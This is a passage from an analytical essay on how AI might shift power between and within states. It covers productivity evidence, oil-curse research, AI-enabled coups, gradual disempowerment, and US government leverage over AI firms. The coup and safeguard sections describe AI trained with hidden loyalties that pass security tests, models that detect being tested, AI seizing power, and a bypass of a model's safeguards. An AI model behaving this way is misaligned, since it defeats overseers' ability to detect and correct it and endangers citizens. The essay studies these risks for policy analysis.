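| Political effects | Higher incomes make the government more popular and its alliances stronger | Job losses cause unrest and turn voters against AI |

The fourth mechanism could even make being first a disadvantage. The country with the most powerful AI may also be the first to lose control of it, while its rivals learn from the accident.

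To gain power in any of these ways, a country needs AI that can do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. General intelligence alone doesn't make an AI system able to do those tasks. A system might design an excellent submarine, but the navy gains nothing until a shipyard can build it and a crew can operate it.

The cost requirement can limit the use of AI even when AI does a job well. If an AI system does a clerk's work for $15 an hour, a company saves money by using it in a country where clerks cost $30 an hour, but not where they cost $8. Checking the work also costs money. If an engineer needs four hours to do a calculation and three to check an AI's version, even free AI saves only one hour. AI prices are falling quickly, which will make AI cheaper than local workers in many more cases, but checking will get cheaper only if people come to trust the systems or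 can verify the results automatically. CNAS accepts that turning AGI into power could sometimes be unworkable.

Stokes doesn't think China is in an all-out race to AGI. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), he notes that China speaks only of exploring paths to AGI in its current five-year plan, and that it is investing heavily in robots and other AI that acts in the physical world. If practical use matters more than invention, this strategy isn't obviously worse than the American one. Stokes also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, advice that makes sense only if a country can come second and still recover.

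### Why large countries would still gain most

Adapting AI to a country's laws, language and institutions has a large fixed cost, which a big home market spreads over more customers. If it cost $100 million to make an AI system suitable for a country's hospitals, that would be about 30 cents per person in the United States and $20 per person in a country of five million. A large country also has more firms that can experiment, and other firms there can copy what works.

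Large states also have more of what AI needs to affect the physical world. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China generates twice as much electricity as the United States. It also has a huge manufacturing industry that can use AI and build robots. The United States had nearly twelve times as much private AI investment as China in 2024, although Chinese government spending narrows the gap. Both countries have armed forces large enough to buy new weapons in quantity and train whole units to use them.

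None of this implies that one of them would outgrow the rest of the world. Large countries have long had the advantages of size, which raise their gains without stopping others from adopting the same technology. The United States and China also have different strengths, so the same AI could help the United States more in services and China more in manufacturing. Followers can copy what the leader has learned, and slow adoption gives them time to do so. Smaller countries can do well by adopting quickly, as Singapore has, although high productivity doesn't give them large armies.

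The gains might still spread very unevenly. Industrialisation eventually reached most of the world, but some countries industrialised a century or more after Britain, and many spent part of that time ruled by countries that had industrialised earlier. AI use is already higher in rich countries than in poor ones. This view is therefore more reassuring for China, the United States and perhaps the European Union than for countries without reliable electricity.

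### Economic effects so far

AI has so far affected the American economy mostly through construction and share prices. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. Including the effect of higher share prices brings the total increase in output to about 0.6%. Much of the immediate gain from American data centres has therefore gone to the countries that make the equipment.

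Building a data centre raises output even if nobody uses it, so these figures don't show that AI makes workers more productive. Furman believes a small productivity gain has begun, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large".

American labour productivity has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% between 2013 and 2019. CSIS finds that the faster growth looks more like the result of companies shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic than of AI. It tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, and none predicted which industries' productivity would accelerate. But the industry data end in 2024, before AI agents became widely useful. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, also find only small productivity effects from AI and trace the recent improvement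 to causes that predate generative AI.

Surveys suggest that most companies have not yet changed much. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI use among American firms is widespread but shallow, and that measured gains are smaller than executives believe. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7% used AI significantly and 27% didn't use it at all. The firms most often blamed a lack of AI skills, as Ding's theory would predict.

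Small effects at this stage don't rule out large ones later. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), heavy investment before measurable productivity gains is typical of general-purpose technologies. Forecasts vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for given amounts of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or almost 20% over a decade. The present evidence supports the claim that adoption takes time, but it is of little help in judging which forecast is closer.

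### AI that can do the skilled work

The main objection to this view is that advanced AI could supply the skills needed to adopt it, which earlier technologies could not do. An AI system that can do an engineer's job could study a company's records, write the software the company needs, reorganise its procedures and teach its staff, whereas a steam engine couldn't train engineers or redesign a factory. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers in Drezner and colleagues, ask whether AI could drive its own diffusion in this way. AI agents can already finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

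Much faster adoption would make a head start more important. If AI cut the adoption time in the earlier example to one year for country A and six months for country B, A would finish adopting the technology a year before B got it.

Growth could also become explosive, as Erdil and Besiroglu argue. tecunningham (2026) imagines 100 million AI workers, each equivalent to a person, whose number doubles every year. If they were all in the United States, they would soon roughly double its effective workforce each year. tecunningham puts the resulting growth at a third a year, but a standard model in which labour receives two thirds of income gives about 59%, even without more machines or better technology. Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, concludes from theory that once AI can do all economically valuable work, growth depends on the expansion of compute. That would favour the United States,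 which has most of the world's compute.

However, a country short of engineers could also use AI workers if the leading companies sold their services or cheaper models were good enough. This would speed up adoption in follower countries and could even help them most, since they have the greatest shortage of skills. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that the gains will arrive slowly than against the claim that they will spread.

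Even unlimited skilled labour would need physical capital, which takes time to build. Running more AI workers requires more chips and power stations, and Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the AI build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. The rest of the economy needs investment too, and Furman notes that American spending on factory construction fell by 22% over the past year.

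Slow industries would also hold back average productivity growth, much like the weak links in Jones's model. *On not feeling the AGI* quotes an argument about two products that people want together, one with productivity growth of 50% a year and the other with 10%. If people spend equally on both, average productivity growth is 30%. As the first product gets cheaper, its share of spending falls, and once that share falls to a tenth, the average is only 14%.

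RAND's simulations suggest that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If that lasted for twenty years, the economy would end up about twice as large as it would have been otherwise. This would be a large advantage over a country that refused to use agents, but not nearly enough to produce 99% of world output.

Institutions cause delays that intelligence alone can't remove. AI might take only an hour to prepare a hospital's application to use a new treatment, but the regulator could still require a two-year trial. Courts have to decide who pays for an AI system's mistakes, and workers may resist losing their jobs. Governments can change many of these rules, and are most likely to when they fear a rival. They also have fewer people to persuade in secret military projects than in hospitals or schools. The case for slow diffusion is therefore strongest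 for living standards and heavy industry, and weakest for cyberweapons, which need few new factories and no public acceptance. A country could gain a dangerous lead in cyberweapons long before AI had made most of its citizens richer.

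## The view that the main danger lies inside the winning states

Even if many countries gain from AI, most of the gains within each country could go to a few people. Some writers think the worst outcome of state-led AI is a government that no longer needs its people. Its rulers could be rich and safe from foreign attack, with little reason to share power with citizens who contribute almost nothing to the economy or the army.

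Governments have always needed taxes, soldiers, officials and workers. The people who supply these things can refuse to, so rulers have had to bargain with them. AI could supply all four. AI workers would produce profits to tax, robots and drones could replace soldiers and police, and software could do the work of a ministry. A strike or a mutiny would then threaten rulers much less, and they would have less reason to offer votes, fair courts or good schools to prevent one.

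### What rulers have needed from their people

Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, but had to recall it in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this kind of dependence led states to build more responsive institutions. The paper adds that rulers who wanted educated workers and motivated armies had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights.

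*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that supports one step of this argument. A treatment built around taxation led villagers to monitor public officials more closely, while one built around a windfall did not. People seem to watch a government more carefully when they think it is spending their own money.

But being needed has never been enough to make people free. The Soviet Union needed workers and soldiers as much as any democracy did, and slave owners needed their slaves. People gain power from being needed only if they can organise and withhold their work. AI would therefore remove one support for political freedom, and how much that matters depends on how strong the others are.

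### Evidence from oil wealth

Oil gives a government income without much help from its citizens. Political scientists call countries that depend on such income *rentier states*, and many of them are autocracies. The usual explanation is that rulers use the money to keep taxes low, spend generously and buy the loyalty of the armed forces.

The link between oil and autocracy might be a coincidence, so it helps to look at what happens when the oil starts to run out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Their democracy index, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, gives Denmark 92 at its highest and Saudi Arabia 1 at its lowest. They compared each country with its own past and with the average trend among the 36.

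Before the peak, the countries followed that trend. Fifteen years after it, their scores had risen by about 9 points relative to the trend, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. A 13-point rise is substantial, but the average score in the sample was only 37, so it would leave a typical country well short of Denmark. Protests for democracy also became more common, and government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP within ten years in the countries with data, as the theory predicts. Andersen and colleagues are cautious about calling oil the cause, because other events could have coincided with the peaks.

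In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) found no general tendency for oil to reduce democracy. They used data going back to 1800 and followed each country over time, so that lasting differences between countries wouldn't be mistaken for effects of oil.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the relationship changed around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democratic more than twice as often. Foreign companies had taken most of the profit from oil until governments seized control of the industry, mainly in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They also criticise Haber and Menaldo for studying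 the histories of oil states without comparing them with other countries, which became much more democratic while the oil states became only slightly more so.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score on a 100-point scale by 1 point over five years if the increase came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Lall (2017) treated missing data differently and got results that support theirs. Other researchers find the effect after 1980 fragile, or suspect that events particular to the Middle East and North Africa explain most of it.

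Most of the research suggests that oil helps existing autocracies survive. Ross reports that a combined analysis of 29 studies found that oil has a clear negative effect on democracy. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that a general resource curse exists, but they find substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. There is much less evidence that oil destroys democracies, since studies of that question have mixed results. If AI income works like oil income, it would help the Chinese Communist Party stay in power, but it wouldn't necessarily turn the United States into a dictatorship.

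AI could have a stronger effect than oil, because an oil state still needs people to guard its palaces and run its ministries. But the comparison fits only if governments get the income. Oil seems to have become a problem for democracy once governments began receiving it, while most AI profits currently go to private companies.

### How AI could make a coup easier

A small group might be able to seize power long before AI replaces most workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that this could happen even in an established democracy. They worry about AI that is loyal to a leader instead of the law, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. Each would remove something that has stopped coups in the past.

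Coup leaders have always needed other people to obey them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. When rebel troops occupied Berlin in 1920, civil servants refused to work for the new government and a general strike brought it down within a week. Robots and AI administrators built to obey the head of government would not have refused. A government could introduce such systems openly and for good reasons, such as saving soldiers' lives, but the danger would come from letting one person decide whose orders they follow.

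Human disobedience doesn't always protect democracy. In the same German crisis, army commanders refused to defend the elected government. But a would-be dictator can't know in advance who will refuse orders, and that uncertainty probably prevents some attempts to seize power.

Hidden loyalties would remove the need to recruit people who might talk. If a plot needs 50 people and each has a 2% chance of informing on it, the chance that nobody does is 36%, compared with 94% for a plot of three. The head of an AI company could have a few engineers train military systems that passed every security test but obeyed the plotters once a coup began. Officers would deploy these systems unaware of the plot. AI systems with hidden loyalties could also pass them on to successors they helped train. A foreign intelligence agency might try the same thing, so governments have a reason to look for hidden loyalties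 even if they trust their own officials.

Plotters have also usually faced opponents about as capable as themselves, including judges, journalists, rival agencies and opposition politicians. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could have the equivalent of thousands of excellent strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while everyone else used older systems. This person wouldn't need an army at the start, and could use AI to gain influence until a coup became possible. During an intelligence explosion, a lead of only a few months might be enough.

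Hidden loyalties and exclusive access could become dangerous fairly soon, because they depend mostly on software. Replacing a whole army would take longer, because it requires manufacturing robots. Holding power is also harder than seizing it. As long as people run the power stations, hospitals and tax offices, they could go on strike, as Germans did in 1920. The most dangerous period would begin once AI could also do those jobs.

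### Losing power without a coup

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a slower decline that requires no plot. Companies stop hiring for junior jobs that AI can do, then lay off more senior staff. Power comes to depend on owning land, factories, data centres and AI. Governments and companies lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, much as oil states neglect citizens who don't produce the national income. For example, a government that gets little tax from wages gains little from training nurses or engineers. Laine's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that this shift would entrench the already powerful, because people without capital would have few ways to rise.

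Rulers wouldn't have to follow these incentives, as Drago acknowledged on the Limitless Podcast. If AI made a country 100 times as rich, its government could give every citizen today's average income with 1% of its output. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates already use oil money to provide most of their working citizens with government jobs, though the migrants who make up most of their populations don't get the same treatment. Citizens could live very well under such a government, but they would have little power to object if it became less generous.

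Kulveit and colleagues think that even the rulers could lose control. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, let the systems draft them, and later ask what the laws mean. Each step would save time, but eventually a minister might approve decisions that nobody in the ministry could check without using more AI. Even if every system did what its users asked, the state as a whole could come to serve its own growth and survival instead of anyone's wishes.

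The table compares these routes. The early signs are suggestions, and none of them would be proof.

| | AI-enabled coup | Intelligence curse | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends up in control | One person or a small group | The people who own or direct AI | Possibly no human |
| Does anyone plan it? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| What AI must do first | Replace soldiers, or give one group far better weapons, hacking and planning | Replace most workers | Replace most workers and many decision-makers |
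| Possible early sign | One office gains sole control of military AI | Spending on education falls while income from AI grows | Officials can't explain decisions they have approved |

The claim that rulers would lose control too is the hardest to defend, because a dictator with obedient AI could ask it where their influence was slipping and how to restore it. The best answer is that a ruler who insisted on understanding every decision would act more slowly than foreign rivals who didn't, and so lose ground to them. This pressure would be strong among closely matched powers but weak in a country far ahead of the rest. A world of several equal powers might therefore be safer from conquest by one country but more likely to see rulers lose control.

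*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it should explain why attempts to correct the problem would fail.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a remedy for one problem can make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every unemployed citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but the government no longer needs the citizens' taxes and can threaten to stop their payments. Companies that have grown rich from AI can also lobby against regulation. This argument is convincing once AI has replaced most workers, but weaker for the years before that, when people who feared for their jobs would still have votes, savings and the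 ability to strike.

### Would existing democratic institutions hold?

Norway, the usual counterexample to the oil curse, was already a democracy when it discovered oil in the late 1960s, and it has remained one. Botswana was also democratic when it discovered major diamond deposits in 1967, and it didn't become an autocracy either. The United States and its democratic allies likewise have elections and independent courts before most of the income from AI arrives.

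Guyana is a harder test, because its democracy was fragile when ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015. Its national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025. In 2020, a government that had lost an election refused to give up power for five months. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) mainly blame this on ethnic divisions and an electoral system that gives the presidency to whichever party list gets the most votes. They found few signs that oil was having the effects the theory predicts. Police spending grew more slowly than the budget, and public employment rose only from 22% of workers in 2017 to 23% in 2021. The case is encouraging but recent, as oil production began only in December 2019. The losing government also left only after a regional court ruled against it and other countries applied pressure, and a superpower's government would be much harder to pressure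 from abroad.

Guyana also shows how easily a government can loosen rules meant to restrain it. A 2019 law strictly limited how much oil money the government could spend. The next government rewrote the law two years later, and in 2024 it raised the limits sharply. Swenson and Schmoll don't think higher spending necessarily harms democracy. But a government could loosen a law restricting the use of military AI in the same way.

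Norway's experience is also only partly reassuring. Its oil brought in money, but its governments still needed people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. No democracy has faced a windfall that removed all those needs. Democratic governments can also use AI in undemocratic ways. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems, many of them not especially advanced, across political regimes and finds that features which help authoritarian rule, such as centralised personal data and weak oversight, also appear in democracies.

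### AI that follows the law

A more direct safeguard would be to build AI that refuses illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to make and enforce rules against such misuse, and to check their systems for hidden loyalties. Military AI that refused to attack a parliament would do what the Soviet troops did in 1991. It might be more reliable than people, because nobody could bribe it or threaten its family.

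But anyone able to retrain the AI could remove this protection from every copy at once. A general who wants 10,000 soldiers to break the law has to persuade or frighten a large share of them, while someone with access to the model might need only a single software update. Hidden loyalties are also difficult to check for, since many frontier models can detect when someone is testing them. A government could make secret changes harder by requiring several independent offices to approve any update to military AI.

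Another problem is that rulers can change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament, under heavy intimidation, passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. An AI system that simply followed current law would have obeyed the cabinet from then on. A better-designed system might refuse to help leaders suspend elections or ignore court rulings, even if a new statute allowed it. But then its designers would have a lot of influence over what counts as a legitimate government, and elected officials might reasonably object. Governments may also reject limits that a private company sets, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Law-following AI would therefore work much better against a sudden and plainly illegal coup than against leaders who dismantle democracy gradually through legislation.

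### Spreading access across government

Davidson and colleagues also recommend giving several parties access to the strongest AI. If a legislature and its auditors had systems as good as the president's, they could search contracts, budgets and software updates for signs of a plot. Courts could have their own experts examine military models. Governments could buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, so plotters who corrupted one company's products would still face forces that used another's.

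Shared access would deal well with the problem of exclusive access, but it wouldn't give judges or legislators control of any troops. A court ruling against an illegal order helps only if the forces that received the order obey the court, so shared access works best together with law-following AI. It also helps less when one party controls every branch of government. Opposition parties, regional governments and journalists would then need good systems too, which would increase the risk of misuse or theft.

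China has no independent courts or legislature to share access with. Its senior leaders might still want some of these safeguards, such as a rule that no single official could retrain the army's AI, because a coup by a colleague would threaten them too. That rule would do little for ordinary citizens.

### Foreign rivalry and freedom at home

Competition between countries used to give rulers a reason to treat their people better. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, countries after the Industrial Revolution needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technologies and stay competitive. Advanced AI could reverse this, because a government that kept people in charge of its army and ministries might fall behind one that handed more decisions to AI.

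Rivalry can also help citizens in ways that don't depend on their work. In 1952 the US government urged the Supreme Court to rule against racial segregation in schools, partly because segregation was damaging the country's reputation during its contest with the Soviet Union. Governments that want allies for their AI projects might similarly avoid repression that would embarrass them abroad.

However, foreign threats also give rulers an excuse to take emergency powers. During the Second World War, the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, and the Supreme Court allowed their removal from the West Coast. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends laws that automatically shut down emergency AI systems after a fixed period, and independent boards that can withdraw permission earlier. Expiry dates work only if legislators or officials let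 the powers lapse. American presidents have renewed a national emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. An AI race might have no clear end, so leaders could justify emergency powers for as long as they had a serious rival.

Rivalry between great powers can protect autocrats in other countries too. Political Violence at Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil* (2018) traces the oil curse to the effects of Cold War politics on oil-rich and oil-poor regimes. Perhaps the superpowers supported friendly dictators whether or not they had oil, and when that support ended, those with oil could still pay for their survival. In a contest over AI, Washington and Beijing might overlook repression in countries that hosted their data centres or supplied their minerals.

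Once AI can do most work, rivalry between states is more likely to weaken domestic checks than to strengthen them. Citizens have benefited from rivalry mainly because governments needed them. AI would reduce that need, but rivalry would still give governments an excuse for emergency powers.

### Would a seizure of power lead to a bid for dominance abroad?

A group that had seized power at home would face less opposition to aggression abroad. It wouldn't have to win elections or ask a legislature for money, and it might care less about the trade the country would lose by trying to outgrow the world. Democracies have very rarely fought wars against each other, so a coup in the United States would also remove one of the main reasons its democratic allies have to trust it.

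AI could remove a traditional limit on dictators as well. An army strong enough to conquer other countries may also be strong enough to overthrow its own ruler. Many dictators have therefore divided their armed forces or promoted loyal officers over competent ones, which makes their armies worse at fighting. With reliably loyal AI forces, a dictator could have a strong army without fearing a coup.

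New rulers would also have reasons for caution. Foreign suppliers might cut off essential chips and equipment, and nuclear weapons would still deter them from invading other great powers. Military defeat can end a regime, as it did in Argentina after the Falklands War of 1982. A seizure of power is therefore most likely to lead to a bid for dominance if the country is already far ahead. If it isn't, the new rulers might prefer to secure their position at home and coerce weaker neighbours.

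Preparing to bid for dominance could also make a coup more likely. A government that wanted to surprise its rivals would probably put its best AI into one secret project and let very few people use or inspect it. Those few people would have the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues, and could more easily build hidden loyalties into the systems. They might also use AI without enough human supervision, and a reader of *AI-enabled coups* warns that plotters who rely on AI to seize power would make it easier for the AI to take power itself. Foreign governments would have reason to fear such a project even if they trusted the current leaders, because a coup could hand it to people who had made no promises of restraint.

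## Whether governments or companies end up with the gains

Governments can gain most from AI only if they can get hold of what private companies build. In the United States, companies developed all the frontier models and own most of the chips, and the profits belong to their shareholders. The country could become far richer than any other while its government struggled to pay for schools, or its army could have worse AI than its companies do.

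A government's gains from an AI company depend on whether it owns part of the company, taxes it, buys from it, controls what it releases or exports, or nationalises it.

| | Income | Capability | Control | US record up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-ownership | Yes, if the shares rise or pay dividends | No | Only with votes or vetoes | About 10% of Intel; no announced stake in a frontier AI company |
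| Taxation | Yes, once companies make profits | No | Little | Ordinary corporate tax, plus a cut of some chip sales to China |
| Procurement | No, it costs money | Yes | Some, through contract terms | Contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies |
| Release and export controls | Very little | Early access for testing | Yes, mainly the power to block | Two Anthropic models unavailable for 19 days |
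| Nationalisation | Yes | Yes, if the staff stay | Yes | None in AI |

### Buying shares

In August 2025 the US government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for about 10% of the company. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*, $5.7 billion of this was grant money the government had already awarded but not yet paid. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake was worth as much as $61 billion before a sell-off reduced it to about $41 billion. The administration has announced 43 such deals, at a cost of around $30 billion, mostly in chips, minerals and quantum computing. None of the deals Mint describes involves a developer of frontier models.

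The Intel stake came without a seat on the board, so it brings income but little control. By contrast, the government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets officials veto some of the company's decisions, as CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* notes, but doesn't entitle them to a share of the profits. A government can also influence a company without owning any of it. In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him, reportedly under intense White House lobbying, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Trump then said it was "probably not too late" for the government to buy a stake in Nvidia.

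Talks about the US government taking stakes in AI developers have so far produced only proposals. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year when Trump confirmed it in June. OpenAI would donate shares, and the returns might fund a dividend for American households. By July, Altman was suggesting that all the leading AI companies give the government 5% of their equity, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, its 5% would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $180 for each American.

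Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would take ten times as much, through a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* explains that a seven-member commission would manage the fund and use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress.

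The fund is supposed to pay every American more than $1,000 a year. That would cost about $340 billion a year, or nearly 5% of the fund's value. If the companies kept reinvesting their profits instead of paying dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to raise the money, and would lose some of its votes each time.

Neither plan had led to a law or an announced deal by early December. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* called the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump has said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics, though he was talking about a voluntary scheme. Democrats also plan to investigate the existing stakes, which the administration acquired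 without congressional approval.

### Taxing profits

A tax on profits is much like a shareholding without votes. If an AI company made a profit of $100 billion, the government would collect $21 billion at the 21% federal corporate tax rate. A 5% stake would add less than $4 billion, and only if the company paid out all its after-tax profit.

But the tax money may arrive late. American companies can deduct the full cost of most new equipment immediately, so one that spends its income on chips may owe very little for years. Shares can gain value long before a company makes a profit, which is probably the best financial argument for governments to own some.

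Replacing workers with AI could also reduce the taxes governments now depend on. The US government gets more than four fifths of its revenue from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls, and less than a tenth from corporate tax. It collects about $29,000 a year on an unmarried worker who earns $100,000, including the employer's payroll tax. If the employer replaces this worker with AI that costs $20,000 a year, its profit rises by about $88,000 and its corporate tax by about $18,000. Even if the AI company's whole $20,000 were taxable profit, the government would collect about $6,000 less than before, not counting any tax on dividends or on the worker's earnings from another job. A government could correct this by taxing profits more heavily, but it would have to overcome opposition from companies with a great deal of money for lobbying.

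### Buying AI, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments buy most of their AI capability. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American companies, including Anthropic. The Pentagon later asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans.

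Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that Trump then told all federal agencies, on February 27, 2026, to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that nobody who did business with the military could do any commercial business with it. The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

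In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, along with Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. But in September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one, for reasons explained in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, an argument that would apply to almost any AI supplier.

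In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its own systems but cannot forbid its contractors to do any business with Anthropic. That could change if the full appeals court rehears the case, as Anthropic asked it to in October. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

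The dispute didn't stop Anthropic from growing. Its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, so the whole Pentagon contract was worth less than 0.5% of a year's sales. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Hegseth's announcement, though some defence contractors stopped using it.

The Pentagon didn't have to give in either. By May it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their AI on classified systems. It could exclude Anthropic because several companies had models of similar quality. If one company were far ahead, excluding it would mean fighting with inferior AI. In an early sign of this problem, 17 former officials told the appeals court that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, according to MeriTalk's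 *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

### Controlling release and export

The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary system of early government access to AI models that are advanced at hacking. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing through this order, because the order didn't rely on any law that allowed it.

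Ten days later the Commerce Department instead used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

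OpenAI seems to have responded to this pressure. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on June 26. The administration approved a full release on July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that early access is now voluntary in name only. The libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* makes much the same complaint, citing Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, who has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't "cooperate". The administration finished the early-access framework in August but hadn't published it by mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

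These events are the strongest evidence that the US government can overrule an AI company. In one evening, without a new law, it took the most advanced models of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars off the market. But blocking a model doesn't earn the government any money or give it a better model. It also hurts American companies in their race with China and encourages foreign customers to look for other suppliers, so the government would have good reason not to block the best American models for long.

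The early-access system also has a gap, because it applies to models that a company plans to release. A company that kept its best model for its own use might never have to offer the government access, even if the model was doing most of the company's research. Export controls could reach such a model through the company's foreign employees, as they did at Anthropic, but only if officials knew it existed.

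### Taking over a company

Outright nationalisation would in principle give a government income, capability and control at once. But it would be extremely expensive in the US, because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Buying OpenAI at its latest valuation would cost more than the Pentagon's annual budget.

The president probably couldn't seize an AI company without Congress. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress hadn't authorised the seizure. Congress could authorise a seizure this time, and might do so in a war or after a frightening accident. Even then, the government would need the researchers to stay. A steel mill keeps most of its value when its owner changes, but an AI company may soon fall behind if its best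 people leave.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks seizure is unlikely in most democracies but that nationalisation has already begun in a looser sense, through equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts. This definition is broad enough to cover much of the defence industry. Kalash's argument is still a useful warning that a government could gain most of an owner's control without announcing a takeover.

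### What the companies have on their side

American AI companies can invest much more in AI than their government has so far been willing to spend. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, about four times the cost of all the administration's equity deals. But the companies depend on investors. OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion more this autumn, but cut its target to $15–20 billion as doubts grew about spending on AI infrastructure.

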